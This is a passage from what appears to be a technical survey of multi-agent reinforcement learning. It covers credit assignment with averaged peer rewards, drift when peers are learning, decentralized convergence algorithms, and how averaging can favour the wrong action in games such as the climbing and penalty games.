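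The equal split did worst, and the group's result got worse over time. This reward lacks alignment, meaning that an action can raise the agent's own reward while lowering the group's. When only one night counts, every agent does best by going that night, and together they overcrowd it. The shared total has low learnability, which slowed the agents but didn't mislead them.

### Estimating the peers' share and subtracting it

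If an agent sees only a total, it can still try to work out which part of it comes from the others. Chang and colleagues did this in the grid world from the previous section by writing the total that an agent receives in state i at time t as

gₜ = r(i) + bₜ

where r(i) is a fixed reward that belongs to the state and bₜ is everything else, which changes at every step by a random amount with mean zero.

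The agent estimates r and b with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from indirect measurements. The filter also tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose the agent estimates that r(i), the reward of its current state, is 2 and that b is 10. It expects a total of 12 but receives 15. The filter divides the difference of 3 between the two estimates according to their uncertainties. If the variance is 1 for r(i) and 4 for b, and the two errors are unrelated, the filter adds a fifth of the difference to r(i), raising it to 2.6, and the rest to b, raising it to 12.4. The agent then performs its Q-learning update with 2.6 as the reward instead of 15.

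Because r(i) never changes in the model, the agent becomes surer of it over many visits, while b becomes uncertain again at every step. The filter therefore assigns more and more of each prediction error to b. In a test with a single agent and artificial disturbances that followed the model exactly, the true rewards lay between 0 and 20 and the observed ones between −10 and 250, yet the agent recovered the true rewards apart from a constant offset of about −4. The offset arises because the filter cannot distinguish a constant in r from a constant in b. It does no harm in that grid world, where the task never ends, but in a task that ends at a goal, a constant added to every step's reward could make a longer or shorter route look better than it is.

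The method also worked where the agents affected one another. Chang and colleagues simulated eight mobile relay nodes on a four-by-four grid. The nodes had to move to keep a radio network connected, and their only reward was the network's total performance. Averaged over 10 runs, the nodes that used the filter learned a better policy than ordinary Q-learners.

The filter models b as a slow random walk, so it suits changes that last, such as the rise in the total when the other agents learn their task. It is less suited to noise from the peers' sampled actions, which is new at every step. Peer k's gains and losses at the junction are coin flips, so the last one doesn't help predict the next, and subtracting the last from the next would double the variance. Chang and colleagues suggest adding a term for random variation in the rewards. With that term the filter can average over the coin flips,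 but it needs roughly as many trials as any other average.

The model can also discard effects that the agent should learn. If a robot gives way and its peer finishes six steps later, the reward of 3 arrives while the first robot is somewhere else, and the filter may well count it as part of b. The test with ten agents could not reveal this problem, because those agents didn't affect each other. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be wrong when the model doesn't fit. They show that if every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, the error in the values is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε for γ = 0.9.

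### Averaging only over nearby peers

An agent can also avoid much of the noise by averaging over fewer peers. If it averages over its K nearest peers instead of all m, K replaces m in the formula for the number of trials. In the example with 64 peers, averaging over the nearest 4 reduces the trials needed per action from 111 to 7, provided that the affected peer is one of the 4. If it isn't, which is more likely with a smaller K, the signal omits the agent's effect and no number of trials will reveal it.

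*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the favourable case where the designer knows which agents are irrelevant to an agent's choice. Leaving them out of that agent's policy gradient lowers the variance, and the reduction grows roughly in proportion to the number left out. Yang and Liu's remedy follows a similar principle. They add a term to each agent's update that depends only on the parts of the system the agent affects, such as the load on the servers it sends jobs to. The term reflects how far those parts are from an efficient state given by an engineering model. In their congestion game, the term's variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. The method needs a model that points the updates in the right direction, which many tasks lack.

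Where no sharp line separates relevant from irrelevant peers, the question is how quickly influence fades with distance. Suttle, Sharma and Sadler (2025), in *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks*, answer it for radars that choose how much power to transmit. Each radar's reward is the strength of its own signal relative to background noise and interference from the other radars, and interference weakens with distance. They prove that changing the states and actions of all radars outside a neighbourhood changes a radar's Q-value by at most

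M × (number of radars outside) / (distance to the edge of the neighbourhood)²

where M is a constant that depends on the equipment and on how quickly the system forgets its starting state. A radar can therefore learn from its neighbours' information alone with a limited error.

The bound includes the number of radars outside the neighbourhood, so it loosens as the network grows unless the neighbourhood grows too. It is probably pessimistic, since it treats every outside radar as if it stood at the neighbourhood's edge. On a flat grid, the number of radars at a given distance rises in proportion to the distance, while the interference from each falls with the square of the distance, so the total from outside grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. The proof that a radar can also ignore its effect on the rewards of distant radars needs the further assumption that this effect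 is small. Suttle and colleagues expect this to hold for their radars but leave the proof to future work.

They also assume that an agent's actions do not affect anyone's later position. This holds for the radars, whose power settings do not change how they or the target move, but it fails in a warehouse, where a robot that stops can block the robot behind it, which then blocks the next. Bagnell and Ng measure this spread by the radius of influence, the largest number of agents that one agent can affect within t steps. On a grid where each agent directly influences at most four others, this number grows with the square of t, from at most 5 agents after one step, counting the agent itself, to at most 61 after five. It does not depend on the size of the whole team, so a local average still helps in a very large warehouse. But a neighbourhood wide enough to account for a collision in the next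 step may be too narrow to account for a traffic jam.

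## Changing peer policies and the convergence of Q-values

More trials can overcome noise. Once the peers learn too, however, the correct value itself moves, and more trials may not help.

### The conditions for convergence

A Q-value converges if it gets as close as we like to the correct value and stays there. For a single agent, three conditions guarantee this with probability 1:

- The reward and the next state for a given action in a given state always come from the same probabilities.
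- The agent keeps trying every action in every state without end.
- The learning rates for each action in each state shrink at a suitable speed. Their sum must be infinite, but the sum of their squares must be finite.

The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is infinite, so the Q-value can move any distance from a bad starting value, and the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. If there are no later states, these rates make the Q-value the average of the rewards so far.

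Noise does not violate these conditions, even when other agents produce it. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) points out that an agent whose peers keep fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and that Q-learning can find the agent's best policy against them.

The first condition fails when peers are learning. An agent can choose its own exploration and learning rates, but it cannot keep its peers' policies fixed. When those policies change, the averaged peer reward and the probabilities of the next state also change.

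If a condition fails, Q-values are no longer guaranteed to converge, but they still may, as they did in Claus and Boutilier's matching game. If the peers' policies eventually settle, the conditions hold from then on. But an agent's own learning can keep its peers from settling. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a proof by Leslie and Collins that ordinary Q-learning fails to converge in some small single-state games.

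### How far a Q-value lags behind

At the junction, yielding earns agent i an expected averaged peer reward of p/2, where p is the probability that peer j goes. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the correct value of yielding drops from 0.45 to 0.05, but i's Q-value is still 0.45.

Each update with learning rate α multiplies the expected error by 1 − α. After 7 updates at α = 0.1, about 48% of the error (0.9⁷) is left, and the Q-value averages about 0.24, nearly five times the correct value. By then p may have changed again. If p switches between 0.9 and 0.1 after every 7 updates, the correct value jumps between 0.05 and 0.45, while the average Q-value ends up swinging between about 0.18 and 0.32. The average is then always more than 0.12 away from the correct value.

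The lag is longer for actions that the agent rarely takes, since only the chosen action's Q-value changes. Suppose i learns from the mixed reward with w = 0.5, and pushing saves it a delay worth 0.3, as before. At p = 0.1, pushing is worth 0.125 and yielding 0.025. But i's Q-value for pushing is still −0.075, from when p was 0.9, so i keeps yielding. It has to push 7 times before the Q-value of pushing overtakes that of yielding. If i explores 10% of the time, it pushes in one encounter out of 20, so those 7 trials take about 140 encounters.

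A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the Q-value noisier. At α = 0.5, less than 1% of the error remains after 7 updates, but the standard deviation of the Q-value is 58% of that of a single reward, up from 23% at α = 0.1. At the junction with the distant peer k, the standard deviation at α = 0.5 is about 1.4, which is larger than the gap between yielding and pushing at any p. The noise there requires a learning rate of about 0.01, at which i needs 73 updates to reduce the error as much as 7 updates do at α = 0.1.

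Shrinking learning rates make the lag worse. Suppose i yielded 100 times while p was 0.9, and its Q-value for yielding is the plain average of those trials. If p then changes, i has to yield another 1,900 times to reduce the resulting error to 5% of its initial size. With a constant rate of 0.1, it would need 29 updates. The rates that guarantee convergence for a single agent are therefore a poor choice when peers' policies keep changing.

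### Old experience in deep Q-learning

When a neural network replaces the table, the agent usually stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. An agent learning alone can safely reuse old entries, even those collected under a different policy, because the environment still responds to the same action in the same way.

When peers are learning, the old entries also reflect the peers' old policies. Jiang and colleagues describe the transition probabilities in such a buffer as both non-stationary and obsolete. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, i yields at a steady rate, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. After 20,000 more steps, four fifths of the stored yields were recorded when p was 0.9. The average signal for yielding in the buffer is 0.37, although the correct value is 0.05. More training on the same buffer moves the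 network's estimate towards 0.37, so the lag now depends on the size of the buffer as well as the learning rate.

A smaller replay buffer discards old experience sooner, but leaves the agent less data to learn from. Foerster and colleagues add the training iteration and the peers' exploration rate to the state as a "fingerprint", so that the network can distinguish old experience from new. The network has few examples from the latest iteration, so it must estimate values for that iteration by generalising from earlier ones. The fingerprint therefore helps only if the peers' policies change smoothly enough to be similar in nearby iterations.

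### Equilibria and simultaneous changes

Most convergence proofs for several learners show convergence to an equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Each agent's policy is then a best response, meaning that it does as well as possible against its peers' current policies.

The junction has two equilibria if i learns from the mixed reward with w = 0.5, j learns from its own reward, and the average effect of k is zero:

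| Joint action | i's mixed reward | j's reward |
|---|---|---|
| i yields, j goes | 0.25 | 1 |
| i yields, j waits | 0 | 0 |
| i pushes, j goes | −0.10 | −1 |
| i pushes, j waits | 0.15 | 0 |

The equilibria are "i yields, j goes" and "i pushes, j waits". Suppose i yields and j waits, and both have correct Q-values. Agent i does better by pushing because j waits, and j does better by going because i yields. If they switch at the same moment, i pushes while j goes, and both want to switch back. Two agents that always respond perfectly to each other's last policy can repeat this cycle forever.

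Either agent could end the cycle by keeping its policy while the other switches. A simple way to arrange this without communication is inertia, where an agent with a reason to switch still keeps its policy with some probability. With an inertia of 0.5, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one agent switches, so they reach an equilibrium after two rounds on average.

Inertia works in weakly acyclic games, where agents can reach an equilibrium from any joint policy by switching one at a time to best responses. These include all games with a shared reward, and therefore games with the averaged peer reward when w = (n − 1)/n. With other weights, whether the game is weakly acyclic depends on the game's original rewards. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. This remains true when the opponent's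 reward has a weight below 1/2.

The main approaches differ in which games they cover and what the agents must arrange in advance:

| What the agents do | Games covered | What they reach | What they must coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep policies fixed during shared phases | Weakly acyclic | An equilibrium | The phase times |
| Use phases of their own | Weakly acyclic | An equilibrium | Only a limit on how much phase lengths differ |
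| Use shared phases and remember past results | Same joint policies are best for everyone | The best joint policy | The phase times |
| Learn in turn | Shared reward | An equilibrium | The order of turns |
| Learn at two speeds | Two players with opposite rewards | An equilibrium or an approximation | Nothing |
| Keep exploring heavily | Several classes | An approximation of an equilibrium | Nothing |

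### Fixed policies during shared phases

Arslan and Yüksel published an algorithm in 2017 that removes drift while the agents learn. All agents divide time into the same phases:

1. During a phase, each agent follows one fixed policy, apart from a small, constant share of random actions.
2. It updates its Q-values at every step but does not yet act on them.
3. At the end of the phase, it checks whether its policy is close to the best one according to its Q-values. If so, it keeps the policy. If not, it either stays put through inertia or switches at random to one of the policies that pass the check.

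Agents change their policies only between phases, so within a phase each agent faces a single-agent problem with some noise, and its Q-values approach the correct ones. If the Q-values are accurate enough, the agents follow the best responses that lead to an equilibrium in a weakly acyclic game.

Arslan and Yüksel proved convergence as the phases grow longer and more numerous. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows how many steps suffice. Its bound on the length of a phase grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 100,000. The bound also grows as the rarest state-action pair becomes rarer. As the number of peers increases, the share of random actions has to fall roughly in proportion, which makes the rare pairs rarer still.

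The number of phases can also be very large. Gao and colleagues bound it for an ideal case in which the agents know their best responses exactly. With two agents, two states, two actions and an inertia of 0.5, 48 phases give a 95% chance of being at an equilibrium if one switch is always enough to reach it. With ten states and five actions, each agent has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies, and the bound rises to about 117 million phases. The bound is very pessimistic because it allows for an agent choosing among all its policies, when usually only a few are best responses.

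*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) changes two parts of this algorithm. At the end of a phase, an agent moves the Q-values it acts on only part of the way towards the newly learned ones. Its updates also use the average value of its next actions, including exploratory ones, instead of the maximum. The original proof holds only if agents explore very little, because the best policy for an agent that never explores may not be best for one that does. The new version converges for any exploration rate between 0 and 1 if the phases are long enough, and it reaches an equilibrium among policies that explore at that rate. Switching policies may now take several phases.

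The size of the partial step also affects which equilibrium the agents reach. Martucci and colleagues studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player remembers only whether both players cooperated in the last round. Some settings have two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which each player cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. Smaller steps made cooperation more likely in some cases and defection more likely in others, depending on the gaps between Q-values, so slower learning does not reliably lead to cooperation.

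### Phases without a shared clock

If each agent chooses its own phase times, its peers may change their policies in the middle of its phase. Its Q-values then mix data from before and after the change. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that the approach still works with inertia, which creates periods when no agent changes its policy, and a constant learning rate, which lets agents forget outdated data during those periods.

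Their theorem covers weakly acyclic games in which every state is reachable from every other. All phases must be long, and the longest may exceed the shortest only by a fixed factor, so that no agent keeps disrupting a much slower one. If the exploration and learning rates are also small enough, the agents' policies form an equilibrium at any sufficiently late time with probability as close to 1 as desired. Because the learning rate never shrinks, the Q-values keep fluctuating, and the agents can occasionally leave the equilibrium.

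Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two agents, two states and two actions. In the first state, the agents should match each other's actions. In the second, matching gives a better immediate result, but the agents should choose different actions because this makes them more likely to move to the first state, where results are better. Four of the 16 deterministic joint policies are equilibria, so about a quarter of random starting policies should be equilibria. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. Across 500 runs, the share at an equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 62% after 10,000 steps, 73% after 20,000 and 98% after 40,000. The test did not include ordinary Q-learners or shrinking learning rates, so it shows that the method works in this game but not that both features are necessary.

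### Reaching the best joint policy

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. At the junction, "i pushes, j waits" gives i and j a combined 0.3 before any mixing, while "i yields, j goes" gives them 1. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) shows that the gap between an equilibrium and the best outcome can be arbitrarily large, even when the agents share a reward. In a version of its example, two agents each receive −10 if both choose action 1, 10 if both choose action 2, and −11 if they differ. Choosing action 1 together is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone receives −11 instead of −10.

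Their 2019 algorithm uses shared phases and adds an aspiration level. After each phase, an agent adds up the learned values of its current policy over all states and compares the total with its best total from recent phases. If the current total is nearly as high, the agent mostly keeps responding to its peers as before and rarely tries a random policy. Otherwise, it tries random policies much more often. As a result, the agents leave bad joint policies faster than good ones and spend most of their time at the best one.

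This works in games where the same joint policies are best for everyone. The agents need no information about each other's actions, but the search can take a long time. If each of two agents has four policies and tries a random one half the time, they have at least a 1 in 64 chance of choosing a given joint policy in each phase. With ten such agents, this lower bound falls to about 1 in a billion.

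Other methods reach the best joint policy by changing what an agent estimates. Distributed Q-learning, which a later section covers, ignores disappointing results and is proven to reach that policy in environments without randomness. Jiang and colleagues also describe I2Q, in which each agent learns as if its peers always made the best possible response to its action. These responses do not depend on the peers' current policies, so they stay the same when those policies change. I2Q can work them out if the environment is not random, but how to do so in a random one is an open question.

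### Learning in turn

Agents can also avoid drift by learning in turns. In MA2QL, which Jiang and colleagues survey, one agent updates its Q-values while the others keep theirs fixed. With a shared reward, this converges to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. At the junction, the result can depend on which agent learns first. Starting from "i yields, j waits", i switches to pushing if it learns first, and j then has no reason to change. If j learns first, it switches to going, and i keeps yielding.

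The proof requires each agent to collect new data at the start of its turn, because its old data came from different peer policies. Discarding the old data wastes much of the experience, so the neural-network version reuses it and loses the convergence guarantee. The agents also need to agree on whose turn it is, and in a team of 20 each one learns only a twentieth of the time.

### Learning at two speeds

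Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, proved convergence without phases or turns for two players with opposite rewards. Each agent keeps a Q-value for each of its actions and a separate value for each state, which it updates more slowly. A Q-value depends on both the opponent's current policy and the value of the next state. When the state values hardly change, each state is almost a fixed game that the two players repeat, so each player's Q-values can keep up with the other's policy.

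The agents choose actions by a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values higher probabilities. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more equal. Because rarely chosen actions get fewer updates, an agent divides the learning rate by the probability of the action it took, so that all Q-values in a state move at the same average rate.

If the temperature falls slowly to zero and every state remains reachable whatever the players do, the state values converge to those of an equilibrium. If the temperature stops at a positive floor, a weaker reachability assumption is enough, but an error remains. With three actions per player and γ = 0.6, the bound on that error is about 33 times the floor. In both cases, the policies converge only as a weighted average over time, so the policy in use at any moment may still vary.

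The theorem gives no convergence rate. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used a fast learning rate of 1/c^0.9 and a slow one of 1/c after c visits to a state. After a million visits, the slow rate is still about a quarter of the fast one, so the two learning rates separate very gradually.

The result is of little use for averaged peer rewards. If the opponent's reward is −r, an agent's mixed reward is (1 − w)r − wr = (1 − 2w)r. For w below 0.5, averaging only makes the rewards smaller, and at w = 0.5 both agents always receive zero.

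### Settling through exploration

The cycling at the junction depends on the agents reacting sharply to small changes. If they keep exploring heavily, each responds only slightly to changes in the other's behavior, and those changes can die out. In their review of earlier work, Martucci and colleagues report that softmax learners with persistent exploration converge in important classes of games. These learners reach a quantal-response equilibrium, in which every agent's action probabilities follow the softmax rule and its Q-values are correct for the others' probabilities.

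The junction shows how much exploration this takes. Let i yield with probability y, and let τ be the temperature. In the mixed reward, i's advantage from yielding is 0.5p − 0.15, and j's advantage from going is 2y − 1. The slope of the softmax rule for two actions is at most 1/(4τ), so a small change in p changes y by at most 0.125/τ times as much, and a small change in y changes p by at most 0.5/τ times as much. A change passed from one agent to the other and back is multiplied by at most 0.0625/τ². This factor is less than 1 if τ is above 0.25, so any disturbance fades and the agents can settle at only one point.

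But they play badly. At τ = 0.5, they settle where i yields 57% of the time and j goes 57% of the time, which is not much better than tossing coins. Their combined reward before mixing is about 0.2, compared with 1 at the better equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, there are again two stable points, one near each original equilibrium, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start.

### General games

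Two papers from 2026 study games outside these classes, though their agents adjust their policies directly instead of using Q-learning. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) covers games with any number of players and any rewards. Its target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint policies from which no agent would gain by committing beforehand to a policy of its own. This is easier to reach than an ordinary equilibrium.

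Their method is still slow. In games with H steps, its error after T episodes shrinks like T^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving the error takes about 40 times as many episodes for H = 5 and about 1,300 times as many for H = 10. Discounting helps because the agents can ignore distant steps, and the total time then grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no independent learning rule can reach high accuracy in polynomial time in every such game, assuming that certain equilibrium problems are as hard as complexity theorists believe. Fast methods therefore have to exploit some special structure in the game.

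One such structure is a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. A shared reward is the simplest case. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Etesami for games that have a potential only up to a limited error. It bounds how much agents that learn continuously lose over a finite time compared with playing an equilibrium. The result may suit mixing weights near (n − 1)/n, where the agents' rewards are almost the same, but the size of the error depends on the game.

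### An experiment with learned reward signals

These theorems concern idealised learners, so it would help to know how much harm drift does in practice. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, blames it for part of a large performance gap. The experiment used Simple Spread, a simulated task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. It compared three methods, all of which adjust policies directly:

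- **MAPPO** trains a separate policy for each agent with the help of a central value estimate that uses the full state.
- **IPPO** trains each agent independently.
- **DMARL-RSA**, Akella's own method, also trains the agents independently, but each one has an extra neural network that learns a reward signal from its own observations. The agent adds this signal to its ordinary reward.

Each method trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 25 steps, with three random seeds.

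| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |
| IPPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |

Akella attributes the 26-point gap between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA to drift, the difficulty of credit assignment, and rewards that do not match the team's goal. The argument for drift is based on the familiar equation in which an agent's transition probabilities depend on its peers' policies, but the experiment does not measure drift. Every agent's policy changes during training in all three methods, so drift is present in MAPPO too. MAPPO differs in its central value estimate, which could help with credit assignment or simply give better estimates. It also used a higher learning rate (0.0005 against 0.0003) and four passes over each batch of data instead of three.

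The scores are hard to interpret. The task's reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so MAPPO's positive score of 1.92 must include the bonuses that Akella added for approaching and covering landmarks. Akella writes that DMARL-RSA received the same bonuses, but the list of settings includes only the task reward and the learned signal for that method. If the list is right, the scores are on different scales. Akella also credits the learned signal with a 1.01-point improvement over IPPO and 7.5% better landmark coverage, but the reported results are worse on both counts.

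The comparison between DMARL-RSA and IPPO supports only the narrower conclusion that this learned signal did not help independent agents in this task. An experiment could isolate the effect of drift by training one agent against peers with frozen policies and then against peers that keep learning, with the same rewards and settings. A third run in which the agents take turns learning would show how much of the lost performance this recovers.

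## How averaging over the peers' actions can favour the wrong action

Even with enough trials to remove noise and peers whose policies stay fixed, averaging can rank a worse action above a better one. If an action earns a high reward only when a peer does its part, its average also includes the lower rewards from the peer's mistakes. A safer action can then have a higher average.

### The climbing game

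Claus and Boutilier show this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Because the payoffs are identical, the mixing weight w makes no difference here.

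The best joint action is (a, a), which pays 11. But suppose agent 2 chooses at random, as agents do early in learning. Agent 1's expected rewards are then:

- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Action a, agent 1's part of the best joint action, has the lowest average reward. After 10,000 trials, the standard error of that average is only 0.17, but the average is still about −6.33. If agent 1 acts at random, agent 2's average rewards for a, b and c are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so agent 2 also prefers c.

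How reliable would agent 2 have to be for agent 1 to rank a first? If it plays a with probability q and splits the rest evenly between b and c, agent 1 expects:

- a: 11q − 15(1 − q) = 26q − 15
- b: −30q + 6.5(1 − q) = 6.5 − 36.5q
- c: 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 − 2.5q

For agent 1, action a has a higher average reward than b once the probability q that agent 2 plays a exceeds 0.34, and a higher one than c once q exceeds 0.61. For agent 2, a becomes the best choice once agent 1 plays it with probability above 0.65. Neither agent will play a that often while c has the higher average reward for it, so each agent's cautious choice of c keeps c the better choice for the other.

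The agents move from c to b. While agent 2 mostly plays c, agent 1 earns 6 from b instead of 5 from c, so it switches. Agent 2 then earns 7 from b instead of 6 from c, so it switches too. They stay at (b, b) because an agent that moves to a alone receives −30. If its peer plays only a and b, the peer would have to play a more than 47% of the time for a to have a higher average reward than b.

Claus and Boutilier prove that learners whose exploration and learning rates fade in the right way almost surely settle at an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The proof also covers joint-action learners, which can know all nine payoffs and still choose c, because they too average over what they expect the peer to do. An agent that instead aims for the joint action it rates highest can end up pursuing one it has never tried. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*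 (2026), this approach helped predators catch fast prey on a 5×5 grid, where the team had tried most joint actions, but slowed them down on an 8×8 grid.

### Names and conditions

Wrong ranking has several names in the literature. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) use "relative overgeneralization", which they trace to Wiegand's 2004 work on evolutionary algorithms, for cases where agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary actions of the others. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) use the broader term "action shadowing" for any case where an action looks better than one that could lead to more reward. They describe it as a consequence of the credit assignment problem.

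Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium a "shadowed equilibrium" if one agent's deviation from it can give a lower reward than any single agent's deviation from some other joint action. In the climbing game, (c, c) shadows (a, a), because the lowest reward after one agent deviates from (c, c) is 0, while from (a, a) it is −30. Averaging does not always rank the actions wrongly when an equilibrium is shadowed. If the reward for (a, a) were 100 instead of 11, (c, c) would still shadow it, but the average reward for a against a random peer would be 23.3, the highest of the three actions.

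Averaging can't favour the wrong action when the peer signal is separable, as described earlier, because the ranking of the agent's actions is then the same against every peer policy. Fulda and Ventura make a similar point about tasks in which every agent has one action that is best whatever the others do.

Wei and Luke add that the fault occurs only with at least three actions per agent. To see why for two agents that share a reward and choose once, let (a, a) give a reward of A, (b, b) a smaller reward B, (a, b) x and (b, a) y. If the peer is equally likely to choose a or b, agent 1 prefers b only if A + x < B + y, and agent 2 prefers b only if A + y < B + x. Adding these conditions gives A < B, which contradicts B being smaller, so averaging can favour the wrong action for at most one agent.

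Averaging can favour the wrong action even in a game with two actions if the agents' payoffs differ. In a typical Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If the peer hunts the stag with probability q, a selfish agent prefers the stag only if q is above 0.75. Adding the averaged peer reward with weight w makes the agent's reward also depend on its peer's payoff, which lowers the threshold to 0.75 × (1 − w). At w = 0.5, which is a fully shared reward for two agents, the threshold is 0.375, so the agent prefers the stag even if its peer picks between the two actions at random. Averaged peer rewards can correct the ranking in this game, but they change nothing in the climbing game, where the payoffs are already shared.

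### How exploration adds to the fault

Even a peer that has learned a good action doesn't always play it, because it keeps exploring. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given step is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Matignon and colleagues call the probability that at least one agent explores the global exploration. If each agent explores independently with probability ε = 0.05, the global exploration is about 10% with 2 agents, 40% with 10 and 96% with 64.

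With two agents, exploration at this rate does little harm once they have reached (a, a), since each plays a at least 95% of the time, far above the thresholds of 0.61 and 0.65. In larger teams, exploration can make the best joint action look bad even after everyone has learned it. Suppose that a pays 11 if all agents choose it and −30 otherwise, while c always pays 5. Action a is then better on average only if the peers all play it together at least 85% of the time. If exploring agents always pick something other than a, this condition holds for four agents with ε = 0.05 but not for five.

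A designer can lower ε as the team grows, but keeping the global exploration at 10% with 64 agents requires an ε of about 0.0016. Each agent then explores only about once in 600 steps and takes a long time to learn about its other actions. The number of agents that matter is usually smaller than the whole team. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that push an object towards a goal, and at most 16 of them could affect the object at once.

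*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) points out that exploration can change the outcome of a whole episode as well as of a single step. Longer tasks make this more likely. If two agents with ε = 0.05 need 20 steps to finish a task, the chance that at least one of them explores along the way is 87%. The paper describes agents being pulled towards wide but lower peaks in the reward landscape, where they are more likely to succeed together. According to Wei and Luke, Wiegand showed that averaging over peers' actions can draw agents into a poor solution even when they choose their own actions very randomly.

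### How plain Q-learning performs

Matignon and colleagues tested ordinary independent Q-learners on the climbing game, using the best exploration schedule they found by trial and error. The agents played 1,000 rounds per run and ended up preferring (a, a) in only 16% of 500 runs.

The second game in the test, also from Claus and Boutilier, is the penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
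|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

This game has two best joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), so the agents also have to agree on one of them. With k = 0 this is the only difficulty, and the Q-learners succeeded in every run. With k = −100, a and c each average −30 against a random peer, while b averages 0.67. For a to have the highest average reward, the peer has to play it more than 84% of the time if it splits its other plays evenly between b and c.

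Success in the version with k = −100 depended heavily on how fast exploration faded. The agents chose by the softmax rule, with a temperature that started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor after every round. Each run lasted 3,000 rounds:

| Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature reaches 1 | Runs that reached a best joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 80 | 0% |
| 0.99 | about 850 | 61.7% |
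| 0.995 | about 1,700 | 84% |
| 0.997 | about 2,830 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | not reached (12 at the end) | 73.4% |

When the temperature fell quickly, the agents probably settled on b before either had a reason to prefer anything else. With the slowest schedule, they were still choosing quite randomly when the run ended. The best schedule lies between the two, and a designer who doesn't know the game has no obvious way to find it.

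The main tests of both games used a learning rate of 0.9, so each Q-value mostly reflected the latest reward, which makes these results an imperfect test of averaging. After one chance (a, a) in the penalty game, both agents can have a Q-value of about 9 for a and keep choosing that action. This may be why they succeeded so often in a game where the true averages favour b.

In a larger version of the penalty game, the Q-learners used a learning rate of 0.1, so their Q-values were closer to real averages. Each agent receives 10 if at least half of them play a and the rest play c, but −100 if fewer than half play a and the rest play c. Each receives 2 if at least half play b and the rest play c, and 0 otherwise. With three agents choosing at random, a averages −7.8, b 0.67 and c about −32, so b again looks best. Yet with two to five agents and a slow enough schedule, the Q-learners reached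 a best joint action in every run.

The averages may explain this. Action c has by far the lowest average, so the agents give it up first, and without c there are no penalties. Against two peers that choose only between a and b, a averages 2.5 and b 0.5, so a now ranks above b. In the climbing game, a and b have similarly low averages, so the agents give up both and move to c. This change in ranking is also unreliable. When the payoff for b was random, the success rate fell to 6% with four agents and 10% with five.

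Averaging can also favour the wrong action in games with several states. In one such game, agent 1 can choose a safe path with a reward of 7 or a path on which both agents must then pick matching actions. Matching gives a reward above 7, but a mismatch brings a penalty of 100. With each agent exploring 5% of the time, Q-learners took the better path in only 6% of 200 runs. With no penalty for a mismatch, they took it in every run.

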